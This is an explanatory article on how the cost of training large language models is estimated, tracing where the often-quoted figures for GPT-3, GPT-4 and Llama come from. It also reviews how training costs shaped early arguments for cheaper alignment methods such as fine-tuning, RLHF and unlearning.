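# The Cost of Training Frontier Language Models

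## How the price of a training run is calculated

The cost of training a large language model is the money a developer spends to produce a system such as ChatGPT. It excludes inference, which is running the finished system to answer queries. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and developers seldom publish what they spend. Outsiders therefore estimate the cost from what they know of the model's size, its training text and the chips. People use these estimates to argue about who can afford to build such models, and whether a developer can afford to retrain one that misbehaves. The calculation is simple, but the results differ because people make different assumptions and define "cost" differently.

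### What developers train, and in what order

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For example, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 16.2 billion words of web pages in its experiments, which came to 22.9 billion tokens.

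A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the passage, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts multiply the list by large tables of numbers called parameters, or weights, which the training process sets. The number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of each token's list. A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,200 has about 100 billion parameters.

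The parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage, a program feeds the model text from a very large collection, and at every position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The program compares these with the token that actually follows, computes the error (the loss) and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The open models listed in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, were pretrained on 1 to 36 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model continues text fluently, but it may well follow a question with more questions rather than an answer.

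Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, these are scored, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, happens at this stage. The boundary between pretraining and post-training depends partly on how developers label the training. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose database many cost estimates draw on, explains in *Estimation* that it counts training as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way, or if a distinct phase plainly starts from a pretrained model.

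The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produced the released model, without the experiments that came before.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a transformer, training takes about

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

where a text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

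The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. The forward pass, which runs a token through the model, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how the parameters should change, takes about twice as many. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the reason. At each layer, the program calculates how the loss would change with every parameter, which is used to adjust the parameters. It also calculates how the loss would change with the layer's inputs, which is used to adjust the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass and takes another 2 operations per parameter. The two passes together therefore take about 6 operations per parameter for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot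 Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reaches the same total by multiplying the forward pass's 2 operations by 3 to account for the backward pass.

The European Commission also uses training compute, with 10²³ FLOP as one criterion in its guidelines on general-purpose models. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, one of the guidelines' examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, listed at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same number.

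For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. The layers of these models contain many feed-forward blocks, called experts, but send each token to only a few of them, and the parameters in the others do no arithmetic for that token. *UberWeb* lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the computation about thirtyfold.

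The rule underestimates the work because it omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of omitted work to counted work as the passage length divided by eight times the model's width. A model with a width of 8,000 that trains on passages of 8,000 tokens therefore does an eighth more work than the rule predicts, and at 64,000 tokens it does twice as much. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) uses a fuller count for three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, and gets totals 12 to 20 per cent above the rule. Errors of that size are minor compared with those introduced by converting the work into money.

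Reinforcement learning is calculated separately because the model has to write the text it then trains on. For one common method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 operations per parameter for every token the model writes: 2 for the forward pass that writes the answers, 2 for a second forward pass that runs them through a reference model, and the usual 6 for the training step. Fine-tuning on ready-made examples takes only the 6.

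### From operations to dollars

A chip's manufacturer states a peak speed in FLOP per second. Training runs fall well short of it, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and the share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. One chip in use for one hour is a chip-hour. The conversion, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write as a single equation, has two steps:

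**chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)**

**cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

By the rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The run therefore takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $8.3 million.

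Now suppose that the model, the text and the chip stay the same, but utilisation is 20 per cent and the price is $3 per chip-hour. The chip-hours double to 8.3 million and each costs 50 per cent more, so the run costs $25 million.

Both sets of assumptions are plausible. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilisation for large runs. In estimating costs for two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They chose the lower utilisation because the developers' H800 chips match the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but have slower memory and slower links. Across these two ranges, the cost of the hypothetical run varies from $7 million (35 per cent utilisation at $1.50 an hour) to $33 million (15 per cent at $3.00).

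A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for runs in the common 16-bit format and about one and a half times that for runs in an 8-bit format.

Rental prices change quickly, and nobody sees all of them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from a firm that tracks the chip industry, put one-year contracts for the H100 at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Large buyers negotiate in private, and posted prices often lag contract prices. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals, at $2.74, with a median advertised rate of $3.53. The two series cover different deals and different days, but using the advertised rate instead of the index would raise a cost estimate by more than a quarter. By late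 November rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

Utilisation matters most for reinforcement learning. The model writes its answers one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume far lower utilisation for this stage than for pretraining, though the body of their article gives 5 to 20 per cent and the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. Suppose the invented model answers a million prompts, sixteen times each, at 5,000 tokens an answer. That takes 8 × 10²² FLOP, a little over 1 per cent of the pretraining computation, but at 5 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour it costs about $890,000, or 11 per cent of the pretraining bill.

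When developers disclose their hardware but not the model's details, Epoch AI works backwards, multiplying chip-time by peak speed and an assumed utilisation to estimate the FLOP. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, 2,500 chip-days at an assumed 30 per cent utilisation gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Published chip-hours are better for estimating a price, because they can be converted to dollars without that guess. If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the model's details, Epoch AI can only infer the computation from test scores or press reports. It treats a figure as accurate to within a factor of 3 when the inputs are public, and to within a factor of about 31 when the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges.

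### Four meanings of "cost"

The $8.3 million is a rental price, and many developers own their chips or rent them on private terms. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for four quantities. To apply them to the invented run, we assume that it used 4,000 new chips for 43 days and that a bare chip sells for $15,000.

| Kind of cost | What it counts | Invented run |
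|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | The part of the hardware's value used up during the run, plus energy | $4.9 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting the chips | $8.3 million |
| Acquisition cost | The price of buying the whole cluster of chips | $120 million |
| Development cost | The final training run plus experiments, failed runs, data and staff | About $18 million, before data |

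Acquisition cost is the simplest to calculate. It covers the chips, the servers that house them and the network that connects the servers. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by about 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the network, which together double it, in this example to roughly $30,000. At that price, 4,000 chips cost about $120 million. A company needs that money before it can begin, so acquisition cost is the relevant figure for questions about who can enter the field.

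The cluster can train other models after the run ends, however, so amortised cost includes only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues base that loss on how quickly newer chips improve in computation per dollar, and at their rate a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. In 43 days the invented cluster loses just under 4 per cent of its value, or $4.6 million. Electricity adds about $0.3 million if each chip draws one kilowatt, cooling included, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The formula simplifies by assuming that value declines smoothly. Rents for the H100 rose by almost 40 per cent in the months up to March 2026, when the chip was more than three years old, and an owner who followed the formula would have lowered the chip's book value while its rental income was rising.

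Cloud-price cost is popular largely because it needs the fewest inputs. It includes the cloud company's margin, and Cottier and colleagues found that it is about twice the amortised cost on average. They expect it to overstate what a developer with its own chips pays, even though they use a low price by default. That price is the rate for a three-year commitment, which they chose because the quotes they requested were well below the listed prices. Acquisition cost is ten to a hundred times amortised cost, and they estimate that it was twenty times for GPT-4.

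Development cost is the broadest of the four and the hardest to estimate from outside. Cottier and colleagues multiply the computation of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They drew the range from scattered reports about GPT-3, two openly documented models of similar size and Meta's data centres. For the invented run, the median brings amortised cost to about $11 million. Adding staff pay and shares brings the total to about $18 million if they make up 40 per cent of it, which is within the range Cottier and colleagues found for four real models. Their method leaves out data-centre buildings and the purchase of training data.

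The right figure depends on what the developer would have to do again. A developer building a new model from scratch has to pay for the search for a working recipe as well as the final run, but once the recipe is known, only the run has to be paid for. Denain and Wu make a similar point about competitors, who could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original outlay once they know what works. A developer retraining its own model already has the recipe and usually the chips, so the amortised or cloud-price cost of the final run is closer to what it would pay than the other two figures.

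## 2020 to 2023: Where the hundred-million and twenty-million figures come from

People arguing about whether developers can afford to retrain a language model often cite two prices from 2023, a hundred million dollars for ChatGPT and twenty million for Llama, Meta's family of openly released models. They usually don't say which model or which of the four kinds of cost they mean. An older figure, for GPT-3, is a better starting point because its author published the full calculation.

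### GPT-3 and the $4.6 million estimate

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and published how much computation the training took, but not what it paid. The largest version has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the six-operation rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a figure that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) repeats. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the reported total is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the same as the rule's estimate.

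The best-known price comes from Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, based it on Nvidia's V100, the chip on which OpenAI had trained GPT-3. Li assumed that each V100 would perform 2.8 × 10¹³ operations per second and rent for $1.50 an hour:

**3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second × 3,600) ≈ 3.1 million chip-hours**

**3.1 million chip-hours × $1.50 ≈ $4.7 million**

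Li rounded the result down to $4.6 million. In the previous section's terms, this is a cloud-price cost for one training run. It excludes the seven smaller versions of GPT-3, all experiments and all staff pay.

Li also expressed the computation as 355 years on a single V100, although the model was too large to fit on one. At four bytes each, the parameters alone take up 700 gigabytes, and the largest memory Li could find on any one chip was 48 gigabytes, so OpenAI had to split the model across many chips. A thousand V100s working at Li's speed would have needed about 130 days.

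The speed is the least certain input. Li took the V100's peak for ordinary arithmetic and doubled it to allow for the faster 16-bit format. But the chip also has Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, whose peak of 1.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second is four times Li's figure. Li mentioned them in a footnote and doubted that a real run would gain the full benefit. Li's speed is 25 per cent of the Tensor Cores' peak, a little below the 30 to 50 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. With Epoch AI's range, the same calculation gives a cost of between $2.3 million and $3.9 million.

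The price, however, was low. Li wanted the cheapest rental on the market and chose Lambda's own rate, so the same work would have cost more at a more expensive cloud company.

People also quote $12 million for GPT-3, a figure that small changes to Li's assumptions can produce. At $3 an hour and just under 20 per cent utilisation, the run takes 4 million chip-hours and costs $12 million. Keeping Li's price and speed but adding the experiments and failed attempts also gives about $12 million if total computation was 2.6 times that of the final run, which is well inside the range that Cottier and colleagues use. Whoever first gave the figure may have used other numbers, but the difference between $4.6 million and $12 million can be explained without different assumptions about GPT-3 itself.

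Later writers have mostly repeated Li's estimate without its assumptions. Fortune (2024) reported that Lambda had put the cost at over $4.6 million, but misstated GPT-3's size as 175 million parameters instead of 175 billion. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) does mention that the estimate used the chip prices of the time, but it also gives the cost of training Google's LaMDA as $66,748, which makes GPT-3 look about seventy times as expensive. The LaMDA figure covers only electricity, calculated by multiplying the 451 megawatt-hours that Google reported by 14.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If each V100 drew its rated 300 watts, the electricity for Li's 3.1 million chip-hours would have cost about $138,000 at the same price, or 3 per cent of the rental bill.

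### GPT-4 and the hundred million

The hundred-million figure comes from an exchange at an MIT event with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Wired reported in April 2023, the month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Altman's main point, as Meyer (2023) recounted it, was that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, people had already speculated that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. When somebody at the event asked Altman about it, he said it had cost more than that but did not elaborate.

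The questioner suggested the $100 million figure, and Altman said only that the cost was more than that. Writing that same month, Meyer dropped the "more than" and gave $100 million as the reported cost of training GPT-4. Fortune restored the qualification a year later and called Altman's remark vague.

Altman was also talking about GPT-4, but ChatGPT at first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series. It went online in late November 2022, according to PYMNTS's *AI Cheat Sheet*. GPT-4 came out several months later, and OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers in March 2023. By the time Altman spoke, "ChatGPT" could mean either model, which probably explains why the cost of one was attributed to the other.

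The cost of GPT-3.5 is unknown because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used. The closest public figures are for InstructGPT, an earlier set of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* puts the supervised fine-tuning of the largest version at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its reinforcement learning at 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. At Li's rates, GPT-3 and both later stages together would cost about $4.7 million. To cost $100 million at those rates, GPT-3.5 would have needed more than twenty times the computation of GPT-3. That is possible, but nobody has produced evidence for it, and Altman's remark is not evidence for it either.

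Altman's figure for GPT-4 is hard to use because he didn't say what it includes. If he meant everything OpenAI spent on developing the model, the ratios in the previous section's worked example imply that a $100 million project included a final run worth about $27 million. If he meant the final run alone, the same ratios put the whole project at about $370 million. He is unlikely to have meant the purchase of the chips, because Cottier and colleagues estimated a twenty-to-one ratio between the cost of GPT-4's cluster and the cost of its final run. At that ratio, a $100 million cluster would imply a run of only $5 million, hardly more than Li's figure for the much smaller GPT-3.

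The remark therefore leaves unclear whether the cost of training GPT-4 again would start at $27 million or $100 million. Later estimates, such as the $78 million that PYMNTS lists, are at least based on a stated method.

### The twenty million for Llama

A further problem is that the name Llama covers several generations of models, and people who say that Llama cost twenty million dollars rarely say which one they mean. Meta announced the first, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. Its largest model had 65 billion parameters. Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023. Meta trained it in sizes of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters but did not release the 34-billion model at launch.

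The earliest traceable figure of this size is for Llama 2 and appeared the day the model launched. Nathan Lambert, who then worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at the AI company Hugging Face, had early access to Meta's paper and published an analysis in his newsletter, Interconnects. He estimated that Meta had spent about $25 million on preference data, but gave the figure as $20 million further down in the same post.

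To produce preference data, human annotators read two answers from a model and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Meta bought its comparisons from outside firms. Lambert's $20 million was an estimate of what Meta paid those firms and did not include spending on chips.

Lambert explained his reasoning the same day in *Llama 2*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space that Willison (2023), another guest, dates to 18 July. He took what Hugging Face was paying for similar data under a small pilot contract, scaled it up ten or a hundred times to match what Meta had done, and arrived at around $20 million. He thought the true figure could be higher, since Meta had asked annotators to record extra information about safety, which slows them down. But he committed only to a figure on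 the order of ten million dollars, and he mentioned rumours of a similar sum for ChatGPT.

One of the podcast's hosts noted that the money was mainly for collecting data, not for GPUs. The heading for that part of the episode, though, refers first to the ">$20m cost of Llama 2" and only then explains that most of this was preference data. The episode's notes also cite Jim Fan, an AI researcher, for a cost above $20 million. Lambert thanked Fan for feedback on his post, so the two may not have reached the figure independently.

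Lambert withdrew the estimate within days. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he explained that he had confused prompts with turns. A conversation in Meta's data has about four turns, and he had not converted between the two. He now expected Meta to have paid about $8 million. A note dated 19 July at the top of the original post describes the error as a factor of two, but the change from $20 million to $8 million is a factor of two and a half, and the summary in that post still gives $25 million. In the follow-up, Lambert also said he expected the whole project to have cost between $20 million and $45 million "all in", but he did not show how he calculated this range.

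The first number was an estimate of annotators' fees, but it kept circulating without the correction and came to be treated as the price of a model. Jivoo, a software company, lists "likely costs $20M+" among the things it learned from reading Meta's paper, without giving a source or saying what the money paid for.

It is unclear whether people have this figure in mind when they compare the costs of Llama and ChatGPT, because the pairing of $20 million with $100 million has no known source. Lambert's post and the podcast are the earliest known places where a figure of about $20 million appears for any Llama model, so they are the most likely origin, but the evidence is circumstantial.

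### What the chip-hours show

Meta published enough about Llama 2 for anyone to check the figure. *Paper Summary* (lawwu, 2023), a summary of Meta's paper, gives totals of 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chip for all four model sizes and 1.72 million for the largest. Dataku's *The real cost of training Llama 2* lists the hours for each size and prices them at $3.06 each, which it gives as Amazon's rate. *LLeMpower* (2024), a study of who can afford to build and run language models, uses a lower cloud rate of $1.50 an hour.

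| Llama 2 model | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $3.06 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 184,320 | $0.28 million | $0.56 million |
| 13 billion | 368,640 | $0.55 million | $1.13 million |
| 34 billion | 1,038,336 | $1.56 million | $3.18 million |
| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | $2.58 million | $5.26 million |
| All four | 3,311,616 | $4.97 million | $10.13 million |

These hours are credible because they imply a utilisation that is ordinary for a large run. Llama 2's largest model trained on 2 trillion tokens, so by the six-operation rule it needed 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Spread over 1.72 million chip-hours, that is about 1.36 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The A100's peak in 16-bit format is 3.12 × 10¹⁴, so utilisation was about 43 per cent.

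The computation does not come near $20 million at either price. Meta would have had to pay about $6 an hour to spend that much on all four models, and more than $11 an hour to spend it on the largest alone. Meta used its own clusters, so its real costs were probably lower than any rental price. Dataku estimates them at $0.85 to $1.10 an hour, based on chip prices, Meta's financial filings and electricity rates. At those rates, the largest model would have cost between $1.5 million and $1.9 million. This is a rough guess because Meta has not published an hourly rate. Electricity was a small part of the cost. *A Survey* (2024), a review of hardware and software for language models, puts it at about $158,000 for all four models.

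*LLeMpower* miscalculates the cost of the 13-billion model. It multiplies 368,000 chip-hours by $1.50 and gets $5.52 million instead of $552,000. The error is easy to miss because $5.5 million is close to the list-price cost of the 70-billion model.

The chip-hours cover pretraining only. Adding Lambert's corrected figure of $8 million for human data to the cost of all four pretraining runs gives about $18 million at list price, or $13 million at $1.50 per chip-hour. Neither total includes experiments, the computation for post-training or the pay of a very large team. Twenty million dollars is therefore a reasonable figure for the whole Llama 2 project, and perhaps a low one, even though the estimate that introduced the number was wrong.

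This figure is a poor guide to what Meta would have paid to train the 70-billion-parameter model again. Meta could have skipped the other three sizes, and it already had the human data. Some of that data might have suited a retrained model less well, because Meta collected its comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from successive versions of the model, so that the reward model would keep up with them. Even if Meta had bought all the comparisons again, the bill would have been about $13 million at list price. If it could reuse them, the bill would have fallen to the $5.3 million pretraining cost in the table, or less on its own chips.

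The first LLaMA is a second possible source of the twenty-million figure. According to a commonly repeated account, Meta used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months to develop those models. If that is right, the total was about 7.4 million chip-hours, which would cost almost exactly $20 million at $2.70 an hour. The match depends on that assumed price, since the same hours cost $11 million at $1.50 and $22.6 million at $3.06. No known version of the twenty-million claim shows this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence.

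In any case, it would describe the development of a family of models, not the training of one. *Llama 2*, a set of online notes on Meta's second paper, puts the largest LLaMA model at about 1 million A100-hours. The notes are a weak source, but the same check as before supports the number. Training 65 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens requires 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which a million A100-hours would supply at about 49 per cent utilisation. A cluster of 2,048 chips uses a million chip-hours in about three weeks. The three smaller models had 53 billion parameters in total and trained on no more text than the largest, so together they needed less computation than it did. All four final runs should therefore have taken no more than about 2 million chip-hours.

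More than 5 million of the 7.4 million chip-hours would then have gone to experiments, failed runs and idle time. Total chip time would be nearly four times what the final runs needed, close to the top of the range Cottier and colleagues use for development. At $2.70 an hour, training the largest LLaMA model again would have cost about $2.7 million.

The table lists each figure and the model it describes. If a row has no source in the second column, the first publisher of the calculation is unknown.

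| Figure and model | Who gave it | What it counts | How well it is supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 million, GPT-3 | Li at Lambda | Rental of V100 chips for one run | Well: OpenAI published the computation, and Li stated the assumed speed and price |
| $12 million, GPT-3 | No identified source | Unknown | Poorly, though modest changes to Li's assumptions produce it |
| More than $100 million, GPT-4 | Altman, at MIT in April 2023 | He did not say | A first-hand statement from OpenAI's chief executive, but undefined and with no upper limit |
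| $100 million, ChatGPT | No identified source | Unknown | Not supported: it appears to be the GPT-4 figure attached to the wrong model |
| $20–25 million, Llama 2 | Lambert, in Interconnects | Preference data only | Withdrawn: Lambert cut it to about $8 million |
| $20–45 million, Llama 2 | Lambert, in Interconnects | The whole project | An informed guess, and chip-hours plus human data make the lower end plausible |
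| $5.3 million, Llama 2 (70 billion) | Dataku | Rental of A100 chips for pretraining | Meta's chip-hours are solid, but the price is a list price and probably above Meta's own cost |
| $10.1 million, Llama 2 (all four sizes) | – | The same, for the whole family | As for the 70-billion model |
| $20 million, first LLaMA family | – | 7.4 million chip-hours at $2.70 | Weakly: the hours are unconfirmed and the price is the one that makes the sum fit |

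## 2021 to 2023: The case for avoiding retraining, and cheaper fine-tuning

Alignment researchers were citing the cost of training in their arguments before anyone had estimated it at a hundred million dollars for GPT-4 or twenty million for Llama. They pointed out that pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars, while its behaviour may need correcting many times, because developers discover new faults and because people's values differ between places and change over time. No developer can afford to repeat pretraining each time, so alignment needs cheaper methods.

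### How alignment papers put the argument

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), of OpenAI, made an early case for avoiding retraining in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wanted GPT-3 to behave appropriately in different social settings, and wrote that training a model from scratch for each one "is not scalable". Even a developer who could afford it would struggle to find enough pretraining text that reflected the desired behaviour.

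They fine-tuned the finished model on 80 questions and answers instead. They chose sensitive topics, wrote down the position the model should take on each, and hired a professional writer to answer the questions in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. Human raters then scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The fine-tuned models matched the intended positions better than both the original models and models fine-tuned on 100 ordinary passages from books and Wikipedia. The effect was greatest in the largest model, which kept its abilities almost unchanged. The results were uneven: the words the models used most distinctively for women no longer included a slur but now leaned towards masculine traits ("Tomboy"),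 and the smaller models still linked Muslims with terrorism.

In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) were more concerned with change over time. They asked GPT-3 to summarise texts from several countries and found that the summaries often drifted towards opinions common in the United States. For example, GPT-3 turned a passage of Australia's firearms act into a warning about lost liberties. They called training runs "extremely expensive", though they gave no price, and said retraining was "not an efficient method for dynamically realigning values". They favoured fine-tuning on small, targeted datasets like the one Solaiman and Dennison had used, but noted that this still took a lot of human labour.

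In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) of ByteDance proposed a way to make a model forget material such as harmful answers, copyrighted text, or the data of users who have withdrawn their consent. They considered retraining from scratch prohibitively expensive for this, and instead used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make a bad answer less likely. The method also trains on some ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities. It needs only examples of bad output, which users and testers supply cheaply, and costs about as much as light fine-tuning. However, in a preliminary test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, gradient ascent alone stopped the harmful answers after about 1,000 training steps but left the model producing blank space or gibberish instead, and it gave nonsense in reply to harmless questions too.

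*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the "prohibitive" resources needed for retraining among the reasons to develop methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. By 2022, though, OpenAI had published figures on the resources alignment required in practice.

### What alignment cost OpenAI in 2022

The figures are for InstructGPT, the set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes three steps. First, contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, for each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that the models had written. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used the pairs to train the reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred answer w and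 a rejected answer l, the loss is

**loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))**

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's.

In the last step, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on the reward model's scores, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first step, because a model that drifts too far can produce answers that score well but are not good.

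The supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.8 per cent of the computation for pretraining GPT-3. At the speed and price that Li assumed for GPT-3, they would cost about $83,000, compared with $4.7 million for pretraining. Training the reward model adds little to the total, since OpenAI used one with only 6 billion parameters. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this training took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation.

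The $83,000 figure is probably too low, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. If reinforcement learning ran at a fifth of Li's speed, or about 5 per cent of the chip's peak, the cost would be about $390,000.

It also leaves out the pay of about 40 contractors, which OpenAI did not publish. If each of the 46,000 prompts took 20 minutes of work at $25 an hour, the labour would have cost about $380,000, several times the cost of the computation at Li's speed. OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person "for cost reasons", although its contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. With slow reinforcement learning and these guesses about labour, alignment would have cost about $770,000, or a sixth of the pretraining bill. OpenAI wrote that its data and computation for alignment, including experimental runs, cost a fraction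 of what it had spent on GPT-3.

The proportion can be very different for other models. Lambert's corrected estimate of $8 million for Llama 2's preference data is higher than the $5.3 million list price of pretraining the largest Llama 2 model. The "under 2 per cent" figure is accurate for one model's computation in 2022, before post-training budgets grew, but even then it was a poor guide to the whole cost of alignment.

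Contractors preferred the answers of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' uses, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some post-training improvements help as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, for less than 1 per cent of the cost. Those gains depend on the test, however. InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3 on many standard language datasets, and it usually obeyed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

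### Why pretraining is usually the wrong baseline

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 without repeating the pretraining. RLHF starts from a pretrained model by design, as does the fine-tuning in all three papers above. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that the vast majority of training costs go to pretraining, but ordinary alignment doesn't repeat that step. A cheaper alignment method therefore saves, at most, the cost of RLHF.

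Yao and colleagues compare unlearning with both retraining and RLHF. They call retraining prohibitive and report that unlearning gave better alignment than RLHF in 2 per cent of the computing time. The comparison with RLHF is the useful one, although "better" here means fewer harmful outputs, and the model may avoid those by writing nonsense. If InstructGPT's computation had shrunk by the same proportion, OpenAI would have saved about $82,000. Comparing unlearning with pretraining would put the saving at $4.7 million, but OpenAI was never going to spend that money on changing GPT-3's behaviour.

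A newly pretrained model would still need post-training to align it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it is difficult to align a model through pretraining alone.

The full price of training matters if, for example, a court orders a developer to remove a book's influence from a model, because the only certain way to do this is to train a new model without the book. Unlearning only approximates that result, and Yao and colleagues could not check how closely because retraining a model for comparison was too expensive.

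Pretraining may also be the better place to shape some behaviour. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested five ways of using preferences from the start of training. In the best one, a reward model scored the text and the language model learned which text went with which scores. The resulting models satisfied human preferences much better than models pretrained normally and then fine-tuned with feedback. To get this benefit for a finished model, a developer would have to pretrain it again. The extra cost can be small for a model that has yet to be trained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the existing pretraining text, with no new algorithm, and finds that this complements post-training.

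*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) recommends an intermediate option, continued pretraining on text selected for the values it expresses, but only where every cheaper intervention has failed. Continued pretraining starts from the existing parameters, so it avoids most of the cost of a new model.

### Why RLHF was still hard for small groups

The savings from cheap methods look smaller when the comparison is with RLHF, but many academic groups still could not run RLHF, mainly because it needed too much memory. During ordinary training, a chip has to hold each parameter, its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and running averages that the training program keeps for it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the total at about 18 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need 126 gigabytes, more than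 the 80 gigabytes on the larger version of Nvidia's A100.

PPO also needs four models at once: the model being trained, a fixed copy of it for the drift penalty, the reward model, and a critic, which predicts the final score while the answer is still incomplete. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) estimated that this takes 220 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so even a small model needs at least three such chips.

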